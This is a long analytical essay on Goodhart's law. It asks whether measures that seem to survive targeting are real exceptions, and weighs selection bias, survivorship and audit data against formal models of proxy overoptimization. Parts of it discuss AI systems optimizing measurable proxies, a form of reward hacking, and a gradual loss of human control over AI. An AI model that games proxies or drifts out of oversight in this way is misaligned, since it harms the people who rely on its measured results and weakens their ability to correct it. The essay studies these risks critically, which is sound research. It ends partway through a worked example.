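# Selection bias and weak optimization pressure in apparent counterexamples to Goodhart's law

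## What would count as a counterexample to Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure of something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the measure as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England for many years and who coined the law in 1975. Social scientists have since applied it to exam results, crime statistics, hospital stays and citation counts. AI safety researchers use it to explain why a system trained to raise a score may fail to achieve what the score is meant to measure. Yet some measures seem to have been targets for years and still track what they were meant to measure. Whether these are real exceptions depends partly on facts about the measures and partly on how one interprets the law.

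### Three wordings, two readings

In the original case, central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy to help control inflation. There are several measures of that quantity, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. He said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

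Goodhart meant his law as a humorous aside, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later remarked, in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this line than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles". The evidence was thin, and an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates all hit in the same years. The best record among several candidates is also usually due partly to luck, so the chosen aggregates would probably have done a little worse than expected even if nobody had put pressure on them.

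The sweeping version came two decades later, when Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it into the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, notes that she was writing about examinations. She argued that exam results separate individuals less well once everybody expects good ones. This claim is narrower than the slogan, because an exam that every pupil passes no longer separates the pupils, but they may all have learned a good deal.

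Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar idea independently, and perhaps earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more reason others have to tamper with it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. His example of police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes illustrates both parts of Campbell's law. Officers could make the solved share misleading by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he had perhaps not committed, which would distort both the statistic and the justice process.

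What counts as a counterexample depends on whether Goodhart's law is read as a universal claim, as in Hoskin's wording ("every"), or as a tendency, as in Goodhart's ("tend to"). One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that every targeted measure fails, but the claim that targeted measures usually fail allows for exceptions. If four in five failed, a hundred targeted measures would still yield about twenty successes, and someone could list them all without providing evidence against the law. To change the estimated failure rate much, one would have to select measures without regard to their outcomes and count both successes and failures.

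Campbell plainly saw distortion as a tendency, not a certainty. He observed that the US census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to it, and he wanted researchers to study the institutions behind them. That seems the right response to a single success. One success refutes the claim that targeting a measure always distorts it, but few careful people would defend that claim. The success is mainly useful as a clue to the conditions under which targeting works.

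### The terms, on one example

Suppose an office worker who wants to get fitter buys a wristband that counts her steps. Fitness is her *goal*, but it is hard to measure, so she uses her step count as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For the first month she glances at the count in the evening and sometimes walks home instead of taking the bus. Both her step count and her fitness rise.

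Then her employer offers a cash prize for the highest monthly count. The prize increases *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how capably people or machines try to raise the proxy. She gives up her weekly swim because swimming adds no steps, and she keeps walking on a sore knee. The *turning point*, the level of pressure beyond which raising the proxy further lowers the goal, is somewhere around here. A colleague goes further and leaves his wristband overnight in a motorised cradle that rocks it. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when the count keeps improving under pressure while fitness stalls or declines.

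The employer grows suspicious and compares the wristbands with the step counters in people's phones. The phone count is a *check measure*, a second measure that isn't the target and is used to test whether the proxy still tracks the goal. But the colleague has put his phone in the cradle too. This creates a *shared error*, a distortion that raises both the proxy and the check measure, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Resting pulse would be a better check because the cradle can't lower it, though illness and coffee also affect it. If the employer only ever compares the two step counts, the gap between steps and fitness can widen for years as *unnoticed drift*. If the firm then announces that its step target has worked and cites the phone counts as proof, it has produced an *apparent counterexample* to Goodhart's law.

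Too loose a definition of "failure" would rule out counterexamples in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. They also describe a milder version that is unavoidable, because any imperfect proxy is partly goal and partly error, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for some error. The staff with the highest step counts will on average be less fit than their counts suggest, though probably still fitter than most.

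If every such gap counted as a failure, the universal reading would be trivially true and no counterexample could exist. A broken correlation also doesn't show that anyone is worse off. The prize might destroy the correlation between steps and fitness across the office and still leave nearly everyone fitter than before. The open question is the stricter one of whether the goal stops improving or gets worse. That depends heavily on the amount of optimization pressure, and there are formal results on when it happens.

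### The slow-failure story and its critics

The stakes are higher when the optimizer is a machine. The best-known account of how this could gradually go wrong is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its first part, "You get what you measure", contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he *should*. Someone trying to persuade Bob can try many approaches and keep whatever works, but someone trying to help him decide can't do this because there is no quick signal of success. Christiano draws the same contrast between lowering reported crime and reducing actual crime, between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live good lives, and between increasing wealth on paper and gaining real control over resources.

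The easy-to-measure goal in each pair already gets more than its share of effort. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a measurable quantity. He expects societies to use it to pursue proxies, which will eventually stop tracking the goals they stood for. In his account, companies will raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces will make the public feel safer by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors will believe their money is changing the world because their advisers manipulate them, and legislators will appear to be solving problems.

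For a while, people notice flaws in the proxies and fix them. Eventually this work becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error against some measurable objective. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for some time and the appearance of prosperity is also being optimized. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He describes what would happen if people failed to solve enough of the underlying technical problem, but said in the comments that he thought they would most likely solve enough of it to avoid catastrophe. The second part of the post deals with AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

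The harm in this first part is a long-run loss of control, and people could live comfortably in the meantime. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) pointed out that the original post left vague why people could not reverse the process before it was too late and how bad the resulting world would be. One reason Clarke gave for expecting the loss of control to last was that people would honestly disagree about whether things were going badly, since for a time they would be better off in absolute terms than they are today.

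A critic on the same forum, LessWrong, objected later in 2019 that history gives little support to any of this. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems with linear constraints. To plan his own meals with it, he carefully gathered nutritional data and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed. The prescribed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next run prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and settled on a common-sense diet. In the critic's view, people normally do as Dantzig did. They apply a new technique too widely, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop, usually without much harm.

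The same critic had two further objections. First, a good deal of machine learning was already in use by the end of the 2010s, and there was no particular sign of the story coming true, even though a gradual process should show up early. Second, it was unclear why ease of measurement was the dimension to worry about. Machine learning was also better at tasks with plentiful data and worse at reasoning about causes, and one could tell alarming stories about those imbalances too.

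One of several people who replied thought the story applied only once AI ran a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, so neither history nor the 2010s could offer much of a test. This person expected machine learning to overcome its other weaknesses in time, and thought the most likely to persist was optimizing what people measure instead of what they mean. Another pointed out that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore, whereas later systems act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. As evidence that the problem had already begun, the second person cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social-media algorithms built to maximize clicks were changing their users into more predictable people. The same person mentioned that Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, said Facebook had since changed its system.

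The Dantzig story seems to me weaker evidence than it first looks because his error was so obvious, a point the replies only touch on. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is not a reasonable meal. If the computer had returned a pleasant menu that was slightly short of some nutrient missing from his tables, he might have eaten it for years. The anecdote supports the claim that people catch gross failures when they have an easy, independent check. Christiano was worried about failures that are harder to see. He said in the comments that if people rated videos of what the AI systems were doing, the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

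The objection that there is no evidence of drift is harder to dismiss. It loses force if the drift would be invisible anyway, but then observation can't distinguish the failure story from success. What slow-failure stories do predict is a separate question. Russell's claim about what the algorithms did to people, as the reply presents it, is not supported by any measurement. Anyone who demands measurements from a success story should demand them here too.

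### Three doubts about the successes

People who doubt the slow-failure story can also point to targets that appear to have worked, usually under-five mortality, homicide counts, vaccination coverage as measured by household surveys, ambient air quality and polio surveillance. Such a case would be strong evidence only if someone had chosen it before knowing the outcome, capable people had both the motive and the means to manipulate the number, and a check that did not share the number's distortions showed the goal still improving.

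One objection to apparent counterexamples is selection bias, since people may have picked them because they succeeded. Thousands of measures are used as targets, so a handful of successes proves little about the rest. The same objection applies to the failures, which circulate because they make good stories. In the most famous one, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell this story but call it a "supposed" situation. Selection bias weakens a success as evidence about measures in general, but it does not turn the success into a failure, and the measure's good record may well be deserved.

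A flawed proxy can also look sound because nobody has much reason to corrupt it. Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census figures more than the vote counts, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. But the law becomes impossible to refute if, whenever a measure survives years of targeting, a sceptic can reply that the pressure was too low. Anyone who doubts a counterexample on these grounds ought to say beforehand how much pressure would be enough. A measure that holds up under the pressure it will actually face is useful even if a stronger optimizer could break it.

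A report that a proxy still tracks its goal relies on comparing the proxy with some other measure, which may be wrong in the same direction. Those in charge may also have little wish to find out. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not act when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. Still, no one has a perfect measure of health, learning or welfare, and a rule that discards every imperfect check would discard the known failures along with the successes, since people discovered those failures with imperfect checks too. Someone who rejects a particular check should be able to name the distortion that raises both numbers at once, as the cradle does for the wristband and the phone.

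## Were the success stories picked after the fact?

### Selection on the outcome

Political scientists call choosing cases by their outcomes "selection on the dependent variable." Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this misleads researchers, using an example from economic development. Scholars trying to explain why some poor countries had grown quickly tended to study five that had: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers during their fastest growth, and many of the scholars concluded that weak or repressed unions help an economy grow.

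Researchers who argued that repressing workers helped economies grow had looked only at fast-growing countries. They also needed to check whether governments in slow-growing countries repressed workers less. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale, from free unions and legal strikes to unions that were illegal or wholly under government control. She compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. She added that this simple comparison can't refute the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. In the published version of the paper, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard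 to outcome, and each time she reached a different conclusion from the original.

The East Asian figure is the most instructive because a researcher could choose those seven countries by region, without thinking about growth, and still end up selecting fast growers. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in that period, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa.

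The usual list of successful targets has the same weakness. Three of the five come from public health (child mortality, vaccination coverage and polio surveillance), and all five involve physical facts that someone can count. Being countable does not guarantee that a measure will survive targeting. Enemy bodies in the Vietnam War were countable too, and the American body count is a stock example of a measure that failed. Perhaps something narrower protects the successful measures, such as the number being almost the same thing as the goal. A child-health programme exists to prevent child deaths, whereas a body count was only a proxy for winning the war. That explanation seems plausible, but testing it requires looking for failures in which the number was also almost the same thing as the goal.

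Selection bias is also a problem for someone who only wants to explain a single case. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on this bias in qualitative research, argues that researchers should worry about it even if they don't care how far their findings generalize. An official who asks why one vaccination target worked will find dozens of things the programme did. She can't tell which mattered without looking at programmes that did the same things and failed.

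### A list and a cohort

The alternative to listing successes is to follow a *cohort*, meaning every measure that a set of institutions adopted at the same time, regardless of what happened to it later.

Suppose governments adopt 200 targeted measures in the same year, and 20 per cent of them, or 40, keep tracking their goals. Researchers later compare each one with a check measure. Of the measures that track their goals, 90 per cent pass the check, as do 30 per cent of those that don't. So 84 measures pass, of which 36 are good and 48 are bad. Passing the check roughly doubles the chance that a measure tracks its goal, from 20 to 43 per cent, but more than half of the apparent successes are failures that the check missed.

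The same arithmetic for a world where sound measures are rarer, and one where they are more common, gives the following.

| Share of the 200 that really track | Sound measures that pass | Unsound measures that pass | Total that pass | Share of passes that really track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 57 | 66 | 14% |
| 20% | 36 | 48 | 84 | 43% |
| 50% | 90 | 30 | 120 | 75% |

A diligent author could publish a list of five successes in either world, because nine sound measures pass the check in the 5 per cent world and ninety pass in the 50 per cent world. The list's existence therefore hardly helps a reader tell which world he lives in.

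If five measures were drawn at random, the chance that all five really track their goals would be about 3 per cent in the 50 per cent world and about three in ten million in the 5 per cent world. Five successes from a random draw would therefore be overwhelming evidence for the 50 per cent world, but the same five are nearly worthless as evidence about the rate if somebody went looking for them.

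A cohort also lets researchers estimate the true rate from the number of passes. With the error rates above, the share that passes equals 0.3 plus 0.6 times the share that really tracks, so 84 passes out of 200 imply a true rate of 20 per cent. But this works only if they know how often bad measures pass. If that figure were 20 per cent instead of 30, the same 84 passes would imply a true rate of about 31 per cent, and if it were 40 per cent, only 4 per cent. The denominator is necessary, but it doesn't help much when the check measure might share the proxy's errors.

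### Measures that disappear

The record can look too good even if nobody picks successes deliberately. Institutions drop measures that embarrass them or stop being useful, so anyone who surveys the measures still in use sees only the survivors. Suppose the governments in the example abandon the 116 measures that fail the check. A later visitor finds 84 in use, of which 43 per cent track their goals, although only 20 per cent of the original cohort did. If she applies the same check again and its errors haven't changed, all 84 pass.

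Britain's Public Service Agreements show how quickly a set of targets can turn over. In these agreements, introduced in 1998, government departments promised the Treasury certain results, such as lower child poverty or better healthcare, in return for funding. *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, counted 560 targets in the first round. The next three rounds had 160, 127 and 106 targets, and the last had 152 indicators. Someone who examined the 106 targets in 2005 would have seen less than a fifth of the original targets, even if all 106 had been there from the start, which is unlikely.

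The auditors attributed the reduction to a sharper focus on priorities and did not record why each target was dropped. Some had probably failed, and others may have been met or lost their minister. Survivorship makes the remaining measures look better only if failure is a main reason for dropping measures. One contributor to a discussion of Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, who designs metrics for a living, advises dropping a measure once it has improved as far as it will go, because it then provides no new information. An organization that follows this advice retires some of its best measures. The same contributor said that many people use metrics mainly to show that they are doing a good job, and that such a metric can stay useful to them "forever". If those people chose which measures to keep, the flattering ones would survive, whether or not they were accurate.

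The auditors also found that data quality tended to improve for targets that departments carried over from one round to the next, but not for newly introduced data systems. They took this as a sign that departments learn from experience. They may well be right, but a similar pattern would appear if departments were more likely to keep the targets whose data they had got working.

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends scheduled reviews because even well-designed metrics tend to go wrong as the people and systems around them change. That is sensible advice, but the measures that survive such reviews show little about what targeting does to measures in general. Removing bad measures still protects institutions, and if they reliably did it soon after the measures went bad, a high failure rate at adoption would do limited harm. In the example, though, 48 bad measures remain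 in place because the check can't detect their faults.

### How good are the failure stories?

People also select failures by their outcome. Manheim credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education. He says this success helped metrics spread, and that their spread led to "highly publicized failures", but he doesn't count the successes or the failures.

The cobra bounty has given its name to the whole phenomenon, but the evidence for it is thin. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a table of about two dozen examples. The only source it gives there is Horst Siebert's 2001 German book on mistakes in economic policy, published more than fifty years after British rule in India ended. Judging this failure by the standard that sceptics apply to successes would mean asking which officials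 paid the bounty and when, how many snakes they paid for, and whether there were more cobras afterwards.

The Soviet nail factory is even weaker evidence. In the usual version, planners set the factory a target for the number of nails and got huge quantities of tiny ones, then set a target for weight and got a few enormous ones. People generally tell the story without naming the factory or the year, and John and colleagues leave it out of their table. The story clearly illustrates how a target could go wrong, but it should count for almost nothing as evidence that targets do go wrong, or of how often they do.

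A better-documented case comes from Hanoi. In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague offered rat catchers a reward for each dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials began paying for tails instead and extended the offer to the public at one cent a tail. People soon noticed tailless rats running about the city, and some residents started breeding rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats, which were now worthless. John and colleagues draw on a 2003 study by Vann for this account, which has a date, a price and a plausible sequence of events.

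The tailless rats and the breeding are good evidence that people in Hanoi gamed the measure, but even here the bounty's effect on the number of rats remains a guess. The rat population "seemed unaffected" while the count of corpses soared, but nobody had counted the living rats, and John and colleagues themselves say that a continuous rat census isn't feasible.

Retelling can also make the claims stronger. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, summarized the same article in a newsletter and wrote that pressure on a proxy will by default make it "diverge completely from the goal". John and colleagues had written that the pressure "does not guarantee failure" and that by failure they meant only a divergence. They repeated in a plain-language account from the University of Bonn (2023) that a measure under pressure doesn't necessarily become useless.

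### An inherent risk

John and colleagues do claim that the failures in their table have a common cause. They describe every case with the same four parts. A *regulator*, such as a government, has a *goal* it can't observe directly, so it rewards or selects *agents*, such as rat catchers or schools, according to a *proxy*. They also apply this scheme to peahens choosing among peacocks and to the brain's dopamine system, so neither the regulator nor the agents need intentions.

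On this account, two conditions are enough to push the proxy away from the goal. The agents must gain or lose something depending on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer several ways to score high. Some actions advance only the goal, some raise only the proxy, and some do both. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage actions that do both. But actions that raise only the proxy often seem easier, so agents drift towards them and may give up actions that served the goal without raising the score. For example, people offered a bounty for rats found it easier to breed them than to hunt them in sewers.

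John and colleagues also explain why regulators can't simply reward the goal itself instead of a proxy. Regulators can observe and reward only some things, can't foresee every circumstance, and need some way to rank their options. On this account, almost any attempt to steer a complicated system carries the risk. Oliver Braganza, one of the four coauthors, had already suggested in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) that any competitive social system is susceptible to Goodhart's law.

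Geddes's criticism applies to the table, because its authors filled it with examples to which someone had already applied Goodhart's law or a related principle. Even if all of them have high stakes and many ways to get a good score, that isn't evidence that these features cause failure, since many successful targets may have them too. But the case also rests on the argument that people will find the easier route to a reward, which is plausible without the table.

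A greater difficulty is that the theory allows for exceptions but includes no estimate of how common they are. John and colleagues list several things that can limit the pressure. A proxy may be causally tied to the goal so closely that agents can't fake it. It may inflate, as school grades have, and still rank people correctly. The regulator may itself face competition, so a firm whose internal targets go badly wrong loses business and has to fix them. Their central proposition is that the proxy diverges from the goal when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. A defender of the theory can therefore explain away any measure that holds up by pointing to a counterbalance, just as a sceptic can by calling the pressure too low.

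The claim that proxies carry an inherent risk is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 5 per cent or 95 per cent. But the article contains some predictions that could be tested on a cohort. One is that failure becomes more likely as the system grows more complex, which John and colleagues say "remains to be rigorously tested". Another is that proxies diverge less when the regulator would suffer for its mistakes.

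The journal published the article together with twenty commentaries. Some took its argument further, for instance by claiming that proxy failure in academia had already gone beyond what John and colleagues describe. Fernández-Dols (2024) argued that people shouldn't classify proxies as failures or successes at all, because the goal is usually an abstract idea with several meanings that no single number could express. In his view, whether a proxy "succeeds" depends on how willing a society is to keep up the illusion that it has achieved the goal.

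Fernández-Dols has a point about goals such as good education. Manheim makes a milder version of it when he notes that people variously want schools to prepare pupils for jobs, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens, and that these aims can conflict. There may be no fact about whether a measure of good education tracks its goal until someone says which goal they mean. If so, the measure wouldn't belong in a cohort like the one above, where each measure either tracks its goal or doesn't. The point is much weaker when the goal is fewer child deaths. It is a reason to state each measure's goal before counting anything, and perhaps to exclude measures whose goal nobody can state.

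### What the existing rates count

Several researchers and auditors have examined whole sets of measures, or pooled many studies, without selecting only the successes. None tried to estimate how often a targeted measure stops tracking its goal, so their figures need to be interpreted carefully.

Gerrish's *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an overall estimate. Gerrish wrote that many governments had introduced performance management in the hope of becoming more effective, but that there had been little comprehensive review of whether it worked. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, by George and van der Wal, is a meta-analysis of one common form of performance management, paying public employees by results. It combined 48 estimates from 13 studies and found a small positive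 effect on employee and performance outcomes. A broader review for a commission on Welsh public services, the Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement*, concluded that performance management can make services more effective and improves outcomes for the people who use them.

This is evidence against the view that targets usually do more harm than good. But a small positive average doesn't show how often targets help. It would result if every scheme helped a little, and also if a quarter of them helped a lot while the rest did slight damage. If a study measured performance by the targeted number, a school that coached its pupils for the test and a school that taught them well would both count as improvements. A meta-analysis can also include only the schemes that somebody studied, which may differ from the ones that governments adopted.

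*Time out* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, 2018) comes closer to a census. Medicare, the American public health insurer, adjusts doctors' pay according to measures of the quality of their care. MacLean, Kerr, Qaseem and their committee rated the 86 measures on the programme's 2017 list that were relevant to general internal medicine outside hospital. As the trade publication PSQH reported, the criteria were importance, appropriateness, clinical evidence, precision of specification, feasibility and applicability. The committee judged 32 measures valid (37 per cent), 30 not valid (35 per cent) and 24 uncertain (28 per cent).

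According to the American College of Physicians' *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018), 19 of the 30 invalid measures lacked sufficient evidence. A typical fault was not specifying which patients to exclude, so doctors had to treat people who might not benefit. Such a measure was a poor proxy even before it became a target. The committee did not follow patients to see whether their health stopped improving as doctors' scores rose, so a measure it rated valid could still fail under pressure. It might also have rated some measures invalid for lack of evidence that in fact track health quite well.

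The College, which represents physicians, carried out the analysis in response to their complaints about the measures. The people being measured were in effect rating the measures, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong. A comparison reported by MDedge, a medical news service, gives the ratings some support. The committee rated as valid 59 per cent of the measures developed by the National Committee for Quality Assurance and 48 per cent of those endorsed by the National Quality Forum, compared with 27 per cent of measures that neither body had endorsed. So the ratings agreed to some extent with the judgement of outside organizations, although the College itself complained of troubling inconsistencies between leading American organizations over which measures are valid.

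The British audits of Public Service Agreements come closest to a cohort. For each round of targets from 2002 onwards, the National Audit Office examined the *data systems* behind them, meaning the whole process of collecting, analysing and reporting the figures. It judged 30 per cent of 204 systems fit for purpose in the 2002 round, and 50 per cent of 237 in the 2004 round. In the final round, set in 2007, it passed 58 per cent of 153 systems, found that 33 per cent needed strengthening and rated 10 per cent unfit. Nobody chose these systems because they had done well. The interim report, *Measuring Up* (2009), mentions only one omission, the terrorism data systems, which were classified and which auditors examined separately.

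"Fit for purpose" meant that a department had adequate controls against significant errors in its figures and was open about any that remained. The auditors said they did not judge whether the objectives were good or whether the published results were accurate. A well-run exam board could pass this kind of audit while teachers drilled their pupils in nothing but past papers. The auditors passed every data system used for a target on reducing the impact of armed conflict, but noted that the figures couldn't show how much British or international efforts had contributed. A weak data system also doesn't mean that the service it measures got worse.

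The auditors also found that the basis for claiming success was unclear or contestable for 36 per cent of the indicators in the final round. In 9 per cent of cases the data left out part of what the indicator was supposed to cover. For example, one indicator of the criminal justice system's efficiency used budgeted instead of actual spending and did not compare costs with the number of offences brought to justice. If more than a third of a government's most important indicators had no clear standard of success, officials could have declared many of them successes or failures as it suited them.

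The auditors also warned that errors become more likely when the results determine the pay, funding or autonomy of the people who operate the data system, a warning close to Campbell's law. They did not report separate results for measures with high and low stakes. By the final round, 40 of the 152 indicators, about a quarter, had a numerical target, down from 55 per cent of the targets set in 1998. For many of the others, success meant movement in the right direction or a good place in an international ranking. The auditors welcomed the change partly because it reduced perverse incentives. It also means that a study following all 152 indicators for a decade and checking them against people's actual welfare would have consisted mostly of measures that nobody had pushed towards a fixed number.

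## How much optimization does it take before a proxy fails?

Mathematical models and computer experiments can show what happens under stronger optimization pressure, which the British indicators can't, because the researcher defines the goal and can raise the pressure one step at a time. In these studies, the point where further optimization starts to hurt the goal can come early, late or never, depending on what kind of error the proxy contains and what the optimizer sacrifices to raise it.

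### When the error is only noise

The simplest model treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. Suppose a firm hires by test score, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who scores 4 then has an expected ability of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, it reads:

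expected goal = proxy × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

Raising the pressure here means picking the top scorer from a larger pool. The top scorer among 100 applicants has an average score of about 3.5 and an average ability of about 1.8. Among a million applicants, those averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. In both cases the hire's ability falls short of the score, because on average half of the winning score is luck, but the firm still gains by searching further. At any pressure, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected ability, so there is no point at which more searching starts to lower the expected ability of the hire.

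That result depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose luck were heavy-tailed because a marking fault occasionally added hundreds of points. In a small pool, the top scorer would probably still have high ability. In an enormous pool, she would almost certainly have a huge error in her score. That error reveals nothing about her ability, so her expected ability would fall back to the pool's average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. It also proves that the goal's expected value grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit.

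Even in the bad case, the firm loses only the benefit of testing, because independent noise can't make the result worse than hiring at random.

### Four outcomes and two sets of names

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several combinations of goal and discrepancy. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, so the measure overstates the goal when ξ is positive. They keep only the candidates with the highest M and ask whether M and G still correlate within that group. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero, because further selection is useless, and a strong one if it turns negative, because further selection does harm.

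Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises as selection on the proxy gets stronger, then levels off. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed power law, the expected goal rises and then falls back to one half, its average without selection. In the normal case, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers also goes to zero, though extremely slowly, but the expected goal keeps rising.

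That last case suggests that correlation is the wrong thing to watch. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal.

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal as pressure rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
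| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Papers use different names for the same outcome. A goal that rises and then falls back to its average is "strong" for El-Mhamdi and Hoang, but "weak" in this table because it never reaches its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for a goal with a heavier tail than the error, which Majka and El-Mhamdi list under "no Goodhart". This case isn't a Goodhart failure, because the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi also change the sign of the error. They introduce their model as G = M + ξ, where a positive ξ means the measure understates the goal, but their theorems use M = G + ξ.

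Selection can leave the goal worse than no selection would only if the error depends on the goal. In the hiring example, this would happen if the least able applicants were the most likely to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which large errors occur with small values of the goal, and maximizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum of zero. In their example the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a thinner tail isn't always safer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so extreme selection picks those candidates.

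People usually defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlated well with the goal before anyone targeted it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strictly one can select on a proxy with a given correlation, at least when the error is heavy-tailed. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping roughly the top half of candidates, and one of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995.

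But their own examples show how rough the rule is. With a very small error and a goal confined between 0 and 1, the proxy starts to fail at around the top one in 256. With an equally small error and a goal that itself has a power-law tail, it starts to fail at around the top one in four million. With normal distributions it never fails. The initial correlation is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to predict the turning point.

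El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose measure underestimated how addicted users would become to what they had already seen. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Of 100,000 candidates, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was attainable. They are right to say that the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, since they chose the flaw themselves.

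### When the easy gains run out

These models leave the source of the error mostly unexplained. In *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on LessWrong, John Wentworth observes that unrelated noise usually produces no Goodhart effect, and argues that failure requires a trade-off. He illustrates this with the story of the Soviet nail factory. The value of the factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails, but the planners reward only the number. Buying another machine raises the number without changing size or strength, so the number is a good guide to that decision. The trade-off appears when the factory uses a smaller mould, which raises the number by shrinking the nails.

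Even the mould needn't cause trouble at first. A mould picked at random would be as likely to make nails too big as too small, and shrinking oversized nails improves both their number and their usefulness. But managers tend to make improvements that have no downside as soon as they notice them. Once none are left, the factory is at a *Pareto optimum*, where it can't improve one thing without worsening another, so it can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. The total value may still rise for a while if the factory had been making too few nails, each better than it needed to be, but then it falls.

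Wentworth expects most real systems to start with no slack, so that improving one thing makes another worse. That seems too optimistic about how well organizations are managed, since plenty of offices and hospitals probably have slack that a target could remove at no cost to anything else. If so, many targets should do well in their early years, especially in badly run organizations, and those successes would be little evidence of what happens once the slack is gone.

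Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-feature example that lets us follow optimization from start to finish. The goal is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before.

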